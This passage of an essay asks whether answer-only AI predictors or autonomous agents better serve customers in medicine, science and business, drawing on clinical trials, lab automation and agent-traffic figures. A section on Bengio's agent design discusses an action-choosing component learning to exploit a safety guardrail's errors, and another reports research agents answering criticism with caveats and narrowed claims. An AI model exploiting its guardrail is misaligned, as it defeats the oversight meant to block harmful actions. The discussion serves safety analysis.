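University physicians also graded the plans for 59 patients from the records alone. They thought the revised plan would do less harm in about 38% of their ratings and the original in 13%. The physicians who had examined the same patients preferred the revised plan in about 34% of cases and the original in 41%. Abaluck and colleagues picked these cases because the first grades were unusually bad or had changed a lot, so the percentages don't describe ordinary patients. Much of the disagreement was also about the long-term risks of high blood pressure, which the university physicians may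 know more about. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the fall in errors at Penda, which was also measured from written records.

Even a small improvement might be worth the price. The model cost Penda four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. However, Agweyu and colleagues point out that running the whole system costs more than the model alone.

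### People who don't ask the right question

An early version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer pressed a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. The later version checks every visit automatically. Penda solved the problem without giving the software any power to act, because the software still only displays its answer, but at a better time.

The system also needs the right information. Abaluck and colleagues suspected that the health workers' notes left out important symptoms, so they reran the model on the same care plans with the physicians' descriptions of the patients. For every 100 patients, the number of suggestions about drugs and tests that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's rose from 86 to 98, while the number that would have moved it further away fell from 92 to 83. Poor notes therefore explain part of the problem, but the model still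 gave a lot of unhelpful advice with better information.

A better predictor would help with both problems, and it wouldn't need to be an agent. It could detect that nobody had recorded how long the fever had lasted, prompt for that information, and make better use of the reply.

### People who don't believe the answer, or give it the wrong weight

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings in Penda's second trial and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified only 28% of the time.

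Penda had already run into this in its first study. In the first month, visits ended with a red warning unresolved only slightly less often when officers could see the warnings than when the software recorded them silently. Penda then coached officers, discussed real cases with them and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the rate fell substantially. In the second trial, the researchers added no such incentives. Part of the value of the advice therefore depended on managers' work, which a company selling answers would have to do itself or leave to the customer.

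Even people who believe the AI's answer have to combine it with what they already know. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. The AI used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

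When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to them but were no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they rated a condition very unlikely and reduced it when they were uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history did make the radiologists more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. An invented case shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose the chance of a condition is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, making them even, or 50%. The AI's evidence also multiplies the odds by four.

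If the AI's prediction is based on something other than the shadow the radiologist noticed, the radiologist should multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 80%. If it is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing and the answer should stay at 50%. A radiologist who always treats the AI as a separate source, but gives it half weight, multiplies the odds by the square root of four and arrives at 67% both times, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

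Accuracy alone won't solve this problem. The radiologists had seen figures on the AI's performance and 50 examples of its output before they started, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought it inaccurate. The AI's design dates from 2019, so its accuracy doesn't represent current systems, but people may find it just as hard to combine their judgement with a newer system's output.

An answer-only system could combine the radiologist's estimate with its own. The radiologist would enter an estimate first, and the software would return a single probability that allowed for the overlap between the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal combination would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. But radiologists might change what they report once they know how the software uses it, and they would still have to accept the final number.

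Given how radiologists currently use AI predictions, the best arrangement in the study sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement, the best arrangement would send many more cases to a radiologist with the AI's help.

### People who can't carry out the advice

Among small businesses, much can depend on who receives the advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial with Kenyan business owners. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, it ran from May to November 2023 with 640 owners in trades from food to car washing. Half could consult a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp. Four in five had never used generative AI.

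The researchers found no detectable average effect on the businesses' performance. Owners who had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15%, while the others did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better adviser might have told a struggling owner which suggestion to try first and which to avoid. It could also have recommended only what was feasible given the owner's savings and skills. But an owner with no money to buy stock can't act on even an excellent forecast of what will sell. An agent could order the stock but would need the same money, so delegating the task wouldn't remove that obstacle.

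In the Kenyan clinics, too, identifying a problem often didn't lead to testing or treatment. In the second trial, officers with AI advice classified 1,447 patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes and tested 74 of them, or 5%. Of 132 patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 23, or 17%, started treatment. Both rates were higher among officers without AI, at 6% and 24%, but the differences could be due to chance. Some patients may have had good reasons to wait, but for the rest a more accurate diagnosis would have changed little. An agent could book the test and send reminders, but a nurse would still have to draw the blood.

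Customer support has a much smaller gap, because most of the work is writing replies. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers as their company gradually introduced an assistant based on a language model. About 1,300 of them received its suggestions during conversations with customers, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, which by the speed-up formula is equivalent to cutting the time per issue by 13%.

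Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. These results are also old, since the first draft appeared in April 2023 and the models have changed a lot. A newer model could probably write more of the replies correctly, but once its suggestions are nearly always right, the employer has less reason to pay someone to send them.

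This is the opposite of the pattern in the Kenyan businesses, where the strongest owners gained most. A support worker can use a good suggestion almost unchanged, so the assistant makes up for missing skill, whereas a business owner needs skill to choose a suggestion and make it work. Companies that sell answers are therefore likely to do best where the answer is nearly the finished product.

### People who lack the time

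Penda first considered showing its warnings when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to change them. Some officers also wrote their notes after the visit, so the patient might already have collected the drugs when the warning appeared. Penda moved the warnings earlier and coached officers to write their notes during the visit.

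Speed mattered as well. When many officers used the software at once, it became too slow to be useful, and Penda had to rewrite it so that it answered in under three seconds on average. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, which it considered more important than the better reasoning of slower models. For a buyer like this, a more accurate predictor that takes a minute to answer could be worth less than a faster one.

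Like late advice, too much advice can go unused. When Penda's software gave red warnings too readily, officers could start ignoring them. The model in Nigeria made almost four suggestions per patient, although it was told to be brief, and 44% of the health workers called its advice too long. A better predictor could fix this by raising only the points most likely to change the patient's treatment.

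The AI could not give the officer more time to act on its warnings. The median visit in Penda's second trial lasted 11 minutes. If a warning calls for another test, a new prescription and a longer talk with the patient, somebody has to fit those into the visit or drop something else. Software that filled in the test order and the prescription would save some of that time, and this is where delegation has the clearest advantage. Delegation could be partial, with the officer still approving each order with a click.

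### When would delegation help more than better answers?

The Nigerian trial allows a comparison of the two remedies. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify whether each suggestion would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and whether the worker followed it. For every 100 patients, the advising model made about 122 helpful suggestions and 107 unhelpful ones on prescriptions, tests and general advice. The workers followed 55 of the helpful suggestions and 39 of the unhelpful ones, for a net gain of 16.

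The table shows how that net gain would change if the model made no unhelpful suggestions, if somebody carried out every suggestion, or both. It assumes workers would follow helpful suggestions as often as they did in the trial.

| Net helpful changes per 100 patients | Advice as it was | No unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Workers choose what to follow | 16 | 55 |
| Every suggestion is carried out | 15 | 122 |

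Delegating the work, so that every suggestion was carried out, would not have increased the gain from the existing advice, even though the workers were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Better advice alone would have more than tripled the gain. Delegation would then have more than doubled it again, because the workers' choices would have wasted more than half of the better advice's value.

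These numbers are rough. They count every suggestion equally, so a reminder to drink water weighs as much as a life-saving drug, and they treat the physician's plan as correct. One of the unhelpful changes was the worker's fault. The model had said to confirm malaria with a test before treating the patient, but the worker removed the test and kept the drug. The patient did have malaria. Workers might also follow more of the advice if they learned that it was always good.

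Penda's red warnings were closer to the right-hand column, since experts approved of 92% of them. Acting on all of them automatically would have put far more good advice into practice than the officers did. It would also have meant following the 4% that the experts considered unsafe or inappropriate, some of which an officer might have stopped. Whether automation would have been better overall depends on how much harm that 4% would have done.

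Delegation would also give up the learning that advice can provide. During Penda's first study, the share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers learned to avoid the mistakes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of learning among support workers too. A clinic whose software silently corrected every record would probably teach its officers less and depend on the software more.

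## Do science and medicine need AI that runs the research itself?

Bengio and colleagues argue that science can advance quickly with an AI that only proposes theories and experiments, while people do the rest. Drug development mostly supports their argument, because no AI has shortened its slowest stages much. The argument is weaker for work done entirely on a computer, where agents that run for hours without supervision can search data and attempt proofs far faster than anyone could approve their steps.

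### One drug from target to phase III

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI for the first two steps. One system looked for a protein that drives the scarring and picked TNIK, and another designed molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the second system generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with one part of the protein, and how a water-repelling group on the molecule fills a deep pocket. People made and tested the compounds, so the AI only answered questions.

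*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a development candidate took roughly 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives the usual time as three to five years. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18 months and the reported cost of $150,000, because both figures come from the industry.

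The table adds the later stages, with approximate dates from Insilico's announcements. Phase I tests a drug's safety in a few volunteers, phase II tries it on patients, and phase III tests whether it works in a larger group. The last three columns are a judgement about what AI could do at each stage.

| Stage | Time | A predictor could | An agent could | Neither can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
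| Target to candidate | 18 months, to early 2021 | pick targets, design molecules | run searches, order and analyse tests | growing cells, dosing animals |
| Preparing for human trials | 12 months, to early 2022 | flag likely side effects | draft applications | animal safety studies |
| Phase I and preparing for phase II | 16 months, to mid-2023 | suggest doses | schedule visits, process data | watching volunteers for side effects |
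| Phase IIa | 17 months, to late 2024 | pick patients likely to respond | find patients, process data | 12 weeks of treatment |
| Preparing for phase III | 20 months, to July 2026 | estimate the chance of success | draft applications, coordinate hospitals | regulators' deliberations |
| Phase III and approval | unfinished | pick patients likely to respond | find patients, process data | months of treatment, regulators' review |

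The path to phase III took about 83 months, including 18 in which AI chose the target and designed the molecule. At the usual pace, that stage would have taken 36 to 60 months and the whole path 101 to 125, so by the speed-up formula, AI made the path 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. Even if the AI had produced the perfect molecule on the first day, phase III would have started only 18 months sooner.

Agents have more stages to work on. Each patient in phase IIa took the drug for only 12 weeks, so most of those 17 months went on other work, such as finding patients and analysing results. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, told Tech Brew (2025) that better drug design leaves "90 steps" before a drug reaches the market. His colleague Jonah Cool praised AlphaFold in an interview with Fortune (2026), but said that Anthropic wanted to put AI into scientists' daily work, where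 agents could take over slow analysis and coordination.

Analysis is the easiest of these to test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes giving the company's Claude Opus 5 model a contract laboratory's raw measurements of chemical samples and a two-sentence prompt. The model returned finished results in 23 and 19 minutes, and put the purity of one sample at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. That is useful, but it would shorten a seven-year path only if people had been waiting for the analysis.

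Insilico also planned to save time by skipping phase IIb, a larger test in patients, and going directly to phase III in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. This could save more than a year, but Insilico would start the most expensive trial with less evidence.

That evidence is promising but thin. Phase IIa randomly assigned 71 adults in China to one of three doses or a placebo, about 18 per group, mainly to test safety. Forced vital capacity (the air a person can breathe out after a deep breath) rose by an average of 98.4 mL on the highest daily dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo, as *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports. Patients can usually notice a change of about 80 mL. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of phase III on July 7. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that rentosertib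 would be the first drug of its kind if it beats standard care and changes the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

A predictor may help medicine most by preventing failures. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, so a company has to start about ten programmes for each drug it sells. If better predictions doubled the success rate to two in ten, five programmes would be enough. Individual trials would be no shorter, but each new drug would need about half as many patients and half as much money. One drug can't show whether AI has begun to improve these odds, and Kauderer-Abrams said in late 2025 that it was too early to tell.

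### A laboratory that GPT-5 directed

The best-documented case of AI choosing its own laboratory experiments comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company whose robots run experiments in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, nutrients and salts, and the proportions strongly affect the yield.

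In each round, GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes, each repeated four times. Software checked that the laboratory could carry out the designs and translated them into instructions for the robots. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them for about 20 hours and measured the protein. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

The best recipe after six rounds in six months made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The preprint reports 29,527 different recipes, while OpenAI puts the number at more than 36,000. The higher figure may include repeats, since 480 plates with 78 recipes each come to 37,440.

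People did more than load the robots. When results from identical mixtures varied too much, Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. For the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, and the preprint that described the record recipe. Performance jumped in that round, but so much changed at once that it is hard to tell how much of the jump was due to GPT-5's ideas. The $422 figure comes from small tubes that people tested by hand.

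The work also covers only one protein and one production method. Ginkgo Bioworks notes that the preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

Even if GPT-5 deserves most of the credit, letting it act on its own saved little time. If a scientist had spent two days checking each of the six rounds before the robots started, the checks would have added 12 days to about 180, or 7%. The robots mattered much more, because nobody could have mixed that many recipes by hand in six months. An answer-only system could have written the same lists of recipes for the same robots.

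In most laboratories, people still do experiments by hand, so the value of a good design depends on who carries it out. In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that advice from AI gave laboratory novices no significant gain. AI that only answers questions is therefore likely to help a trained biologist more than a beginner, at least in work that takes manual skill.

### Long searches inside a computer

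In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. The laboratory's scientists had asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. The agents picked out about 3,500 candidates and wrote detailed reports on the best 20.

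One agent noticed an unusual pattern of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA next to one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software might have missed the pattern because it sorts sequences by features its designers chose in advance. Experts usually have to look through the results for anything odd, and there is far too much data for them to read.

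Suppose each of the 950 agents took 100 steps (an invented figure) and a person needed one minute to approve each step. The approvals would take 1,583 hours, or about 40 working weeks, for a search that took less than a day. Requiring people to approve every step would remove most of the benefit in this kind of work.

But the agents only read data, ran calculations and wrote reports. People could wait for the 20 reports and decide which to follow up, and Anthropic handled the later laboratory tests. The search needed many unsupervised steps, but none required the agents to act outside the computer.

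How much the agents discovered is in dispute. The enzyme was already known, and Anthropic claims to have found only the repeats and a partner gene beside it. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

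Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

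Mestre's group may have found the system first, and Claude may still have discovered it independently. In that case, the agents found in a day something specialists had thought worth years of study, although the specialists also had to work out what it was. If Mestre's notes reached the model, the search is much weaker evidence for autonomous discovery. Mestre has raised this possibility but has not shown that it happened, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training data to rule it out.

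### Why mathematics moved first

Anthropic observes that most recent discoveries by AI have come in fields where results can be checked relatively quickly. Its main example is the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Agents are now solving several of them a month, including some that had been open for decades.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to agents that work unattended for hours. An agent can try an approach, find the gap in its argument and start again, and the failed attempts harm nobody. If it writes the proof in a formal language, an ordinary program can check every line. Otherwise, mathematicians can read the proof themselves, so they don't need to trust the system that found it.

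One comparison is the design of binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that protein engineers used to need months to design one for a new target. Claude can now produce designs that work, but two outside firms had to make and test them, which still takes weeks. As design gets faster, waiting for the laboratory soon takes up most of the time.

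OpenAI has also claimed to have solved a famous mathematical problem, which led to a dispute like Mestre's. A leading mathematician said he had for some time been using the company's AI to work towards a solution. Such disputes over credit and originality don't affect whether a proof is correct, so a mathematician who wants to use the result can ignore them.

The mathematician ends up with a proof, which is an answer. The mathematics results are therefore good evidence that buyers want systems that can work alone for a long time, but they are no evidence that a mathematician needs a system that can send emails or spend money.

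### Agents that did the engineering and missed the point

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so agents should do well at it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public. One was about describing and controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

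For each paper, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question but none of the findings. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on powerful processors. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help. They had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

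The agents failed at deciding how to use these abilities. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small and badly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Each agent could also send its draft to another copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper. These reviews never recommended acceptance, and they identified many of the faults that human experts later found. The agents needed to start again with a better design, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The rejections don't show that the reviewer was a good judge of research because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, it never saw a good paper and might have rejected any paper it was given.

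Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way. Progress has been fast enough that the current results may already be out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

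Edison Scientific, which grew out of the non-profit FutureHouse, has reported a similar weakness in its research agent Kosmos, which reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours at a time. Outside scientists checked a sample of statements from the agent's reports and judged about 79% of them accurate, but only about 58% of those that combined several results into an interpretation.

These failures partly support Bengio's division of labour. The agents lacked judgement about which theories deserved a proper test, and Scientist AI is supposed to provide that judgement. But better advice might not have saved the two papers, because the agents already had sound criticism and responded to it badly. A researcher who read the same reviews on the second day could have kept charge of the research by telling the agent to start over, while still leaving the engineering to it.

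### Is Google's AI co-scientist answer-only?

Google's AI co-scientist, presented in February 2025, falls between a chatbot and a research agent. A scientist gives it a research goal. Several copies of Google's Gemini model, each with its own role, then propose, criticise and debate hypotheses. Hypotheses that win debates move up a ranking, and further rounds refine the best ones. The scientist receives the ranked list with suggested experiments, and people decide which to run.

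In one test, researchers at Imperial College London asked an AI system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, the system ranked their explanation first. The team had needed about ten years, but that included the experiments that proved the explanation. The team's earlier papers also already contained much of the evidence.

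The co-scientist is answer-only if the term describes what a system can do in the world. It returns explanations and proposals, and nothing happens in a laboratory unless a person acts on them. A drug company satisfied with this arrangement would have no obvious reason to insist on an agent.

If the term also means having no goals, the co-scientist doesn't qualify. In LawZero's terms, its affordances are narrow, but it is strongly goal-directed while it runs, because everything it does is meant to produce higher-ranked hypotheses. Bengio's safety argument would not cover it. Scientist AI would also have to consider many explanations, but it would weigh them by probability, and nobody has yet shown that this produces ideas as good as the co-scientist's.

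The difference could matter to customers as well as to safety researchers. A hypothesis can win debates because it is true or because it is easy to defend, and the ranking alone isn't enough to tell which. A laboratory that needs three months to test each idea can try only four a year, so it would have good reason to pay for probabilities that a seller could show were reliable.

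## Can customers turn a question-answering system into an agent?

Customers can turn a question-answering system into an agent, and have done so since 2023. They need only a scaffold that queries the system about possible actions, carries one out and then repeats the process. How well the agent works depends mostly on what the underlying system has learned about actions.

### How the loop works

Scientist AI would return only a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and returns 0.05. To build an agent, a customer writes a scaffold that submits statements about actions. For the late $4,000 invoice, it could work like this:

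1. The scaffold reads the ledger and the mailbox, and lists the actions it could take next: wait, send another reminder, or offer to accept instalments.
2. It asks the predictor how likely the customer is to pay within two weeks if the company takes each action.
3. The predictor returns 35% for waiting, 42% for a reminder and 55% for instalments.
4. The scaffold picks the highest number, and the mail program sends the offer of instalments.
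5. The next day, the scaffold adds the customer's reply, or the lack of one, to the record and returns to the first step.

The owner now has an agent, although the predictor has only answered questions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes present agents in much the same way, as fixed language models joined to a computer by a "harness", or scaffold. It calls the rule that picks the next action a policy. In the invoice example, the customer wrote the policy, which is to take whichever action has the highest probability of success. LawZero's plan to limit affordances and goal-directedness wouldn't prevent this, because a short program outside the system can supply both.

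A chatbot is even easier to convert, because it can write the next action itself. A predictor needs something else to supply candidate actions. A programmer can write a fixed list for late invoices, but nobody can list every possible software patch. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes a patch and asks the predictor about the consequences. The customer would probably have an ordinary language model suggest several patches and use the predictor to choose between them.

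The predictor also has to model cause and effect. Suppose the company has only phoned customers who seemed to be in trouble, and 40% of them paid within two weeks, compared with 70% of the others. A narrow predictor trained on these records would give a lower chance of payment after a call, so the scaffold would never phone anyone, even if calls help. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to estimate what would happen if somebody intervened, and an agent needs such estimates to select its actions. Many predictors now on sale learn only which events tend to occur together, so they would make poor agents.

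### Four hundred questions for one task

If the scaffold considers 8 candidates at each of 50 steps, it sends the predictor 400 queries. The task costs $4 if each query costs one cent, and $150 if each costs 37.5 cents, the earlier estimate for a forecast that involves reading a lot of news.

A model that writes its own next action needs only 50 queries. If the record starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 1,500 at each step, the model would read 1.94 million tokens and write 25,000, for about $10 at the earlier token prices. A predictor that reread the whole record for each of the eight candidates at every step would read 15.5 million tokens, for about $78. But the seller could process the record once per step and reuse the result for all eight questions, which would remove most of the difference.

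Reliability is harder to get. If every step has to succeed, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the chances of success at each step.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A predictor that answers single questions almost perfectly can therefore produce an agent that fails four in ten long tasks. The table assumes that one mistake ruins the task, which is often too pessimistic. If the scaffold detects and corrects nine in ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%. The predictor can also help detect mistakes by estimating whether the last action worked.

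The list of candidates sets another limit. Suppose each candidate has an even chance of being good, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are bad is then 1 in 256. Over 50 steps, even a perfect predictor would finish only 82% of tasks, because in the rest it would reach a step with no good candidate. Sixteen candidates would raise this to 99.9% but would take 800 queries.

Adding candidates also makes the predictor more likely to have overrated the one the scaffold picks. Suppose eight actions all have a true 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will average about 64%, so the owner will overestimate the agent's chance of success by about 14 percentage points. When some candidates are worse than others, the scaffold will sometimes pick a bad one because the predictor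 overrated it. Ideal Bayesian estimates wouldn't be biased upward by this selection, but a neural network only approximates them.

### Bengio's agent built from a predictor

In the April 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, Wiblin recalled critics' warning that anyone could turn a predictor like Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio now proposes making this conversion himself, but by asking for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

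For the invoice, the safety goal might be to keep the customer. Suppose threatening legal action has a 70% chance of getting the invoice paid and, independently, a 70% chance of keeping the customer. The chance of both is 49%. If offering instalments has a 55% chance of getting the invoice paid and almost never loses a customer, the chance of both is about 54%, so the agent offers instalments.

A combined probability is not enough when the possible harm is serious. An action with a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of disaster scores about 86%, which ranks above a harmless action with an 80% chance of success. Bengio's design therefore keeps the guardrail as a separate check.

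Bengio worries most that the part of this design that chooses actions could exploit the guardrail's errors. If a developer trains the two separately, the part that chooses actions may learn to find ones that the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. He proposes that the system estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the scaffold can reject the doubtful ones. He would also train both parts together as one neural network, to avoid choosing actions where the guardrail's judgments are uncertain.

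Customers who put their own loop around a finished predictor would not get that joint training. Their scaffold also wouldn't learn to defeat the guardrail unless they trained it to, but if it tries thousands of candidates, it could find the same errors by chance.

Bengio says the mathematics behind the predictor's safety also works for the agent. But in the July 2026 theory paper, he and his colleagues leave safety cases for such agents to future work. No paper on the agent seems to have appeared since, so buyers have only Bengio's description of the argument. Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice.

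The paper does identify a problem that any such agent would have when the guardrail blocks an answer. A person would go without the answer, but an agent may be halfway through a job. If it has refunded a customer but not yet corrected the accounts, stopping leaves the accounts wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent therefore needs a cautious default action, which somebody has to design for each kind of work.

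An agentic Scientist AI would also be expensive. Bengio expects it to need about as much computing power as the best commercial models, though he expects that a guardrail can be smaller than the models it checks.

### From AutoGPT to agent kits

Customers have already built agents from question-answering systems. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that used GPT-4 to pursue goals the user typed in. The program repeatedly asked GPT-4 for the next command, ran it, and added the result to the prompt. AutoGPT did the searching and saved the files, while GPT-4 only returned text.

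AutoGPT became one of the most popular projects on GitHub within weeks, which showed how much programmers wanted agents. But it often repeated itself or lost track of what it had done, while the user kept paying for tokens.

The model companies then made such loops easier to build. In June 2023, OpenAI trained its models to return commands in a fixed format that software could run without interpreting free-form text. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Connecting 10 AI applications to 20 tools could take 200 separate pieces of code without a standard, but takes 30 with the protocol, because each application and each tool needs to support it only once. OpenAI adopted the protocol in 2025, and both companies now offer kits that supply the loop, the record-keeping and the requests for human approval.

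The scaffold is now cheap and mostly standard, so if the maker of an answer-only system refused to supply one, a customer could adapt somebody else's. The maker may also have an incentive to start selling agents. OpenAI and Anthropic began by selling text, saw customers build agents from it, and now sell agents themselves.

### Agent traffic on OpenRouter

Menlo Ventures reports that by autumn 2026, agents accounted for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They used 130.9 trillion tokens a week, about seven times as many as human-driven use. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in early February and then grew 37-fold, while human traffic grew fivefold.

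This is good evidence that people who buy access to models use it to run agents. But OpenRouter is only one channel, as Menlo acknowledges, and it serves developers, who use agents unusually heavily. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter. The two kinds of traffic can also be hard to tell apart, since a programmer may approve every step a coding tool takes.

Token counts also overstate how many tasks agents do. In the earlier comparison, an agent used 727,500 tokens on a 30-step task, 291 times the 2,500 used for a question and its answer. If those sizes were typical, seven times as many tokens for agents as for questions and answers would mean about 42 questions for every agent task. So people may still be asking far more questions than they are delegating tasks.

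Tokens also don't measure spending. Menlo estimates that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, handle 19% of businesses' AI use but receive 4% of the spending. If agents' work goes disproportionately to cheap models, agents account for less than 80% of the spending on OpenRouter.

Human traffic grew fivefold in nine months. A company that sells answers would be doing very well if its sales grew that much, even if its market share fell.

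### What does training on long tasks add?

AutoGPT's loop was similar to the loops in today's agents, which suggests that most of the improvement since 2023 came from the models. The OpenRouter figures also suggest this. Agent traffic tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and it overtook human traffic after the releases of Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer can switch an existing scaffold to a new model in minutes but needs much longer to write a better scaffold, so a jump within a week probably came from the model, though some of the jump may have been developers trying out a new release.

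Those models differ from GPT-4 in many ways, including their training. A developer can give a model a task on a simulated computer, let it work through dozens of steps, test the result, and reinforce the choices that led to success. The model practices recovering from its own mistakes, such as putting a file in the wrong folder and causing a later command to fail. Internet text contains few complete records of this kind of work.

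Scientist AI could not learn this way, because its developers must never reward it for the effects of its outputs. Wiblin told Bengio that a year or two earlier, models had been extremely knowledgeable but struggled to navigate a web page, and had needed a lot of extra training before they could act usefully. He asked whether Scientist AI would be just as incompetent in practice.

Bengio replied that the predictor could learn to estimate which actions lead to which results from records of what people or any agents did and what happened next. He compared this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its environment works and uses that knowledge to choose actions.

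This is a reasonable answer for common tasks, since millions of agents now produce such records every day. It is weaker for actions that nobody has tried. If agents in the records have fixed a fault in only two ways, the predictor has to guess what a third way would do. When the guess is wrong, the agent ends up in a situation the records don't cover, and the next guess is likely to be worse. A model that practises on its own tasks can learn from its own mistakes.

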